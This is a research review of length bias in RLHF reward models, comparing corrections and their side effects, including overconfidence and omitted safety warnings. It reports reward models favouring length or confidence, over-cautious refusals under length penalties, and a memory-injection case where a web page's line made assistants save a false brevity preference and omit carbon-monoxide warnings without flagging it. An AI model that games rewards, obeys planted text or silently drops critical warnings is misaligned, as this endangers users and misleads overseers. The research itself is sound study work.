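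The table shows the results on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts.

| Model | Training | Score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 |

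Ordinary GRPO raised the larger model's score from 77.2 to 90.6, which is most of the improvement seen with rescaling. With rescaling, the model scored 92.8 and wrote half as much as after ordinary GRPO. By this benchmark's standard, about half of what the model wrote after ordinary training was unnecessary, although the benchmark relies on a judge model, which may overlook missing facts.

Rescaling did less well in a later test. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods at settings that made answers about a third shorter than training on quality alone did. Rescaling kept only 75.5% of the quality gain for Qwen3-4B and 70.2% for a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash.

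Weng and colleagues trace part of the loss to the way group-based training compares answers. Suppose a group has two answers, one with 300 words and a quality score of 0.80, the other with 200 words and a score of 0.78. The first is better than average, so training should make it more likely. Rescaling for length changes the scores to 0.57 and 0.62, and training now makes the better answer less likely. When they applied rescaling to stored answers with graded scores, it reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of the answers on average. When they converted the same scores to pass or fail, rescaling reversed the direction for 0.3%. Cancelling the reversed updates during training raised the share of the gain that Qwen3-4B kept from 75.5% to 86.8%.

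Their own method first uses quality alone to identify the better-than-average answers. It then gives the shorter of these a bonus, which is larger when their quality is similar. At about the same length as before, the method kept 102.0% of the gain for Qwen3-4B and 98.4% for GLM-4.7-Flash. But if the reward model doesn't lower its score for an omission, the incomplete answer can count as better than average and get the bonus for being short.

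The two studies also differed in how much they shortened answers. Li and colleagues returned answers to roughly their length before training. In the later test, training on quality had lengthened Qwen3-4B's output, including its reasoning, only from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. Rescaling cut it to 2,824, about a quarter below its original length. Removing padding that training has just added is probably easier than shortening a model's ordinary answers.

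### Teaching the reward model to ignore length

A developer can also keep the penalties unchanged and retrain the reward model on pairs that separate content from length, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with padded losing answers. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) built two kinds of pairs from comparisons in which a longer answer, A, had beaten a shorter one, B.

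For the first kind of pair, a language model rewrote A at the length of B without changing its meaning. If the reward model then switched its preference to B, Kim and colleagues concluded that it had preferred A for its length, and trained it on the rewritten pair with B as the preferred response. By their test, length had driven the preference in 47% of nearly 50,000 comparisons. For the second kind, the language model made A's content worse, for example by removing details, while keeping its length. The reward model learned to prefer the original. The first kind of pair reduces the reward for extra words, and the second increases the penalty for missing content, which a flat length penalty can't do.

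Training with the new reward model cut the assistants' average answer from 2,048 to 1,118 on AlpacaEval's length measure. Their length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and their ordinary win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. An earlier method, ODIN, produced answers of similar length (1,026) but had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%, so shorter answers alone do not explain the improvement.

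One weakness is that the winner in the first kind of pair depends on the reward model's own choice. The shortened A might lose because the rewriting made it awkward, even though it still contains a fact that B lacks. Training on that pair would teach the reward model to undervalue the fact. The retrained reward model was also inaccurate on a general test, choosing the better answer in 50.6% of pairs, compared with 48.6% before. Where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is still close to chance, so it had stopped favouring length but hadn't learned to recognise when the short answer was better.

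### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

A correction that shortens answers without lowering the benchmark score may still make them worse in a way that nobody measured. In a clear example, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters, using GRPO with a flat penalty per token. They tested three penalty strengths, with four runs at each.

| | Before training | No charge | Moderate charge | Large charge |
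|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the large penalty, the model was wrong more often on open trivia questions and stated slightly higher confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. None of these problems appeared when the model was trained without the penalty. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them and considered the large penalty a success.

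Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by the link between length and confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and expressing doubt takes extra words. A length penalty therefore discourages expressions of doubt, and the model can gain reward by sounding confident instead of by writing more. They did not directly measure whether the trained model had come to rely more on confidence.

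This is probably only part of the explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. It is unclear why the model got more questions wrong, especially as the test requires little more than a best guess and a probability. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the large penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used only one model and one reward model.

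This model also barely had the fault that the penalty was meant to correct. Ordinary training had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens. The large penalty cut answers to 22 tokens below their original length, so it may have removed more useful text than padding.

Penalising excess may cause a different problem in other models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with the same kind of penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals. Those refusals would replace excess with omission, but Miao and colleagues gave only examples and did not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty.

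### Why a fixed test can miss the damage

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. But whether the correction helps depends on the answers the assistant writes after training, which depend on the model that training started from.

The covariance rule from the theory of anchored training shows how removing a reward for length can make an assistant more confident. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 for every word and also rewards confidence. The starting model's answers vary in length with a standard deviation of 60 words and in confidence with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and both are normally distributed. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, the covariance is −300. With β = 0.05, the reward for length lowers average confidence by 0.002 × 300 / 0.05, or 12 points. Without that reward, the trained assistant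 would be 12 points more confident.

If length and confidence are unrelated in the starting model, the same correction leaves confidence unchanged. If longer answers are more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, the correction lowers confidence by 12 points. The reward model, the correction and every score on a fixed set of test answers are identical in all three cases.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version. They construct four starting models and keep the reward model, the correction, the true measure of quality and the test set the same. With the first model, the correction works cleanly. With the second, quality improves, but an unwanted feature such as confidence also shifts. With the third, such a feature shifts and quality doesn't improve. With the fourth, quality doesn't improve because the correction goes too far. No score calculated on the fixed test set can distinguish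 these outcomes, even if it uses the true measure of quality, and adding more test answers doesn't help.

The proof shows that fixed tests can mislead, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark correlated with the results of training at 0.61. Such tests are therefore informative but far from sufficient.

As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose comparing the answers that assistants write after training with the original reward to those they write after training with the corrected one. Developers would measure the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of both sets. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to separate the four outcomes, but only for the features measured.

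They also retested a published method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts that trend from the reward. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all the answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the ones compared during training, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When one of the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the correction reduced the share of correct picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

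Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had worked without side effects. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, including two where the fall appeared in their own retests. Another twelve, including the study by Kim and colleagues, reported better answers after training but did not adequately track what else had changed. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the trained assistant's answers. Many of these methods may still work, but nobody has checked whether they made assistants overconfident.

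### When the user asks for brevity

A developer could let users choose the length, since they know how much time they have to read. This seems to fit the theory well, because users differ in how bad an omission is for them compared with excess, so no single penalty on length suits them all.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution leave the balance between brevity and completeness to the assistant's judgment. An assistant that follows them has to work out whether someone who asks for short answers wants only less explanation or also wants warnings left out.

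The user's request shows how much they mind reading, which is only half of what is needed to weigh excess against omission. They can't easily say how much they would mind an omission when they don't know what the assistant would leave out.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday questions in which facts saved about the user created a risk that the question didn't mention. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and needs to hear about carbon monoxide. The models answered with neutral memory, with an added note that the user "prefers short, simple answers", or with a request in the question itself to keep it simple. The table shows how often their answers lacked at least one critical item.

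| Model | Neutral memory | Saved preference | Request in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |

With the saved preference, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A saved preference is also riskier than a request because the assistant applies it to later questions that the user wasn't thinking about. The preference may not have come from the user at all. When a web page contained a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings, Gemini and DeepSeek saved it as the user's preference every time. Gemini's later answers lacked a critical item in 93% of cases, and DeepSeek's in 84%.

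Most of the loss came from shortening answers indiscriminately. Averaged over the models, notes about the user made answers 14 percentage points more likely to lack a critical item, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. Short answers can still include the essentials. Given the saved preference, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and still said to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage and windows. After reading the planted line, it replied only "Under an eave or awning."

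These models were following an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what a length penalty does during training. It also doesn't show that people came to harm. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and another model played the user. That model made harmful or uninformed plans about equally often in nearly every condition, perhaps because it already knew much of what the answers left out.

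Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder version of the test, where the saved notes described an anxious user who preferred short answers and the question also asked the assistant to keep it simple. One remedy was an instruction never to leave out critical information and to say when details were missing, but the assistants mostly responded by adding disclaimers. Gemini's rate of incomplete answers fell only from 68% to 58%, and DeepSeek's from 47% to 31%.

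The other remedy had the model list one to three essential points before it saw the notes about the user, then write a simple answer that included those points. This cut the rates to 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek but required an extra call to the model. The user's wish for brevity then applies mainly to points they can do without.
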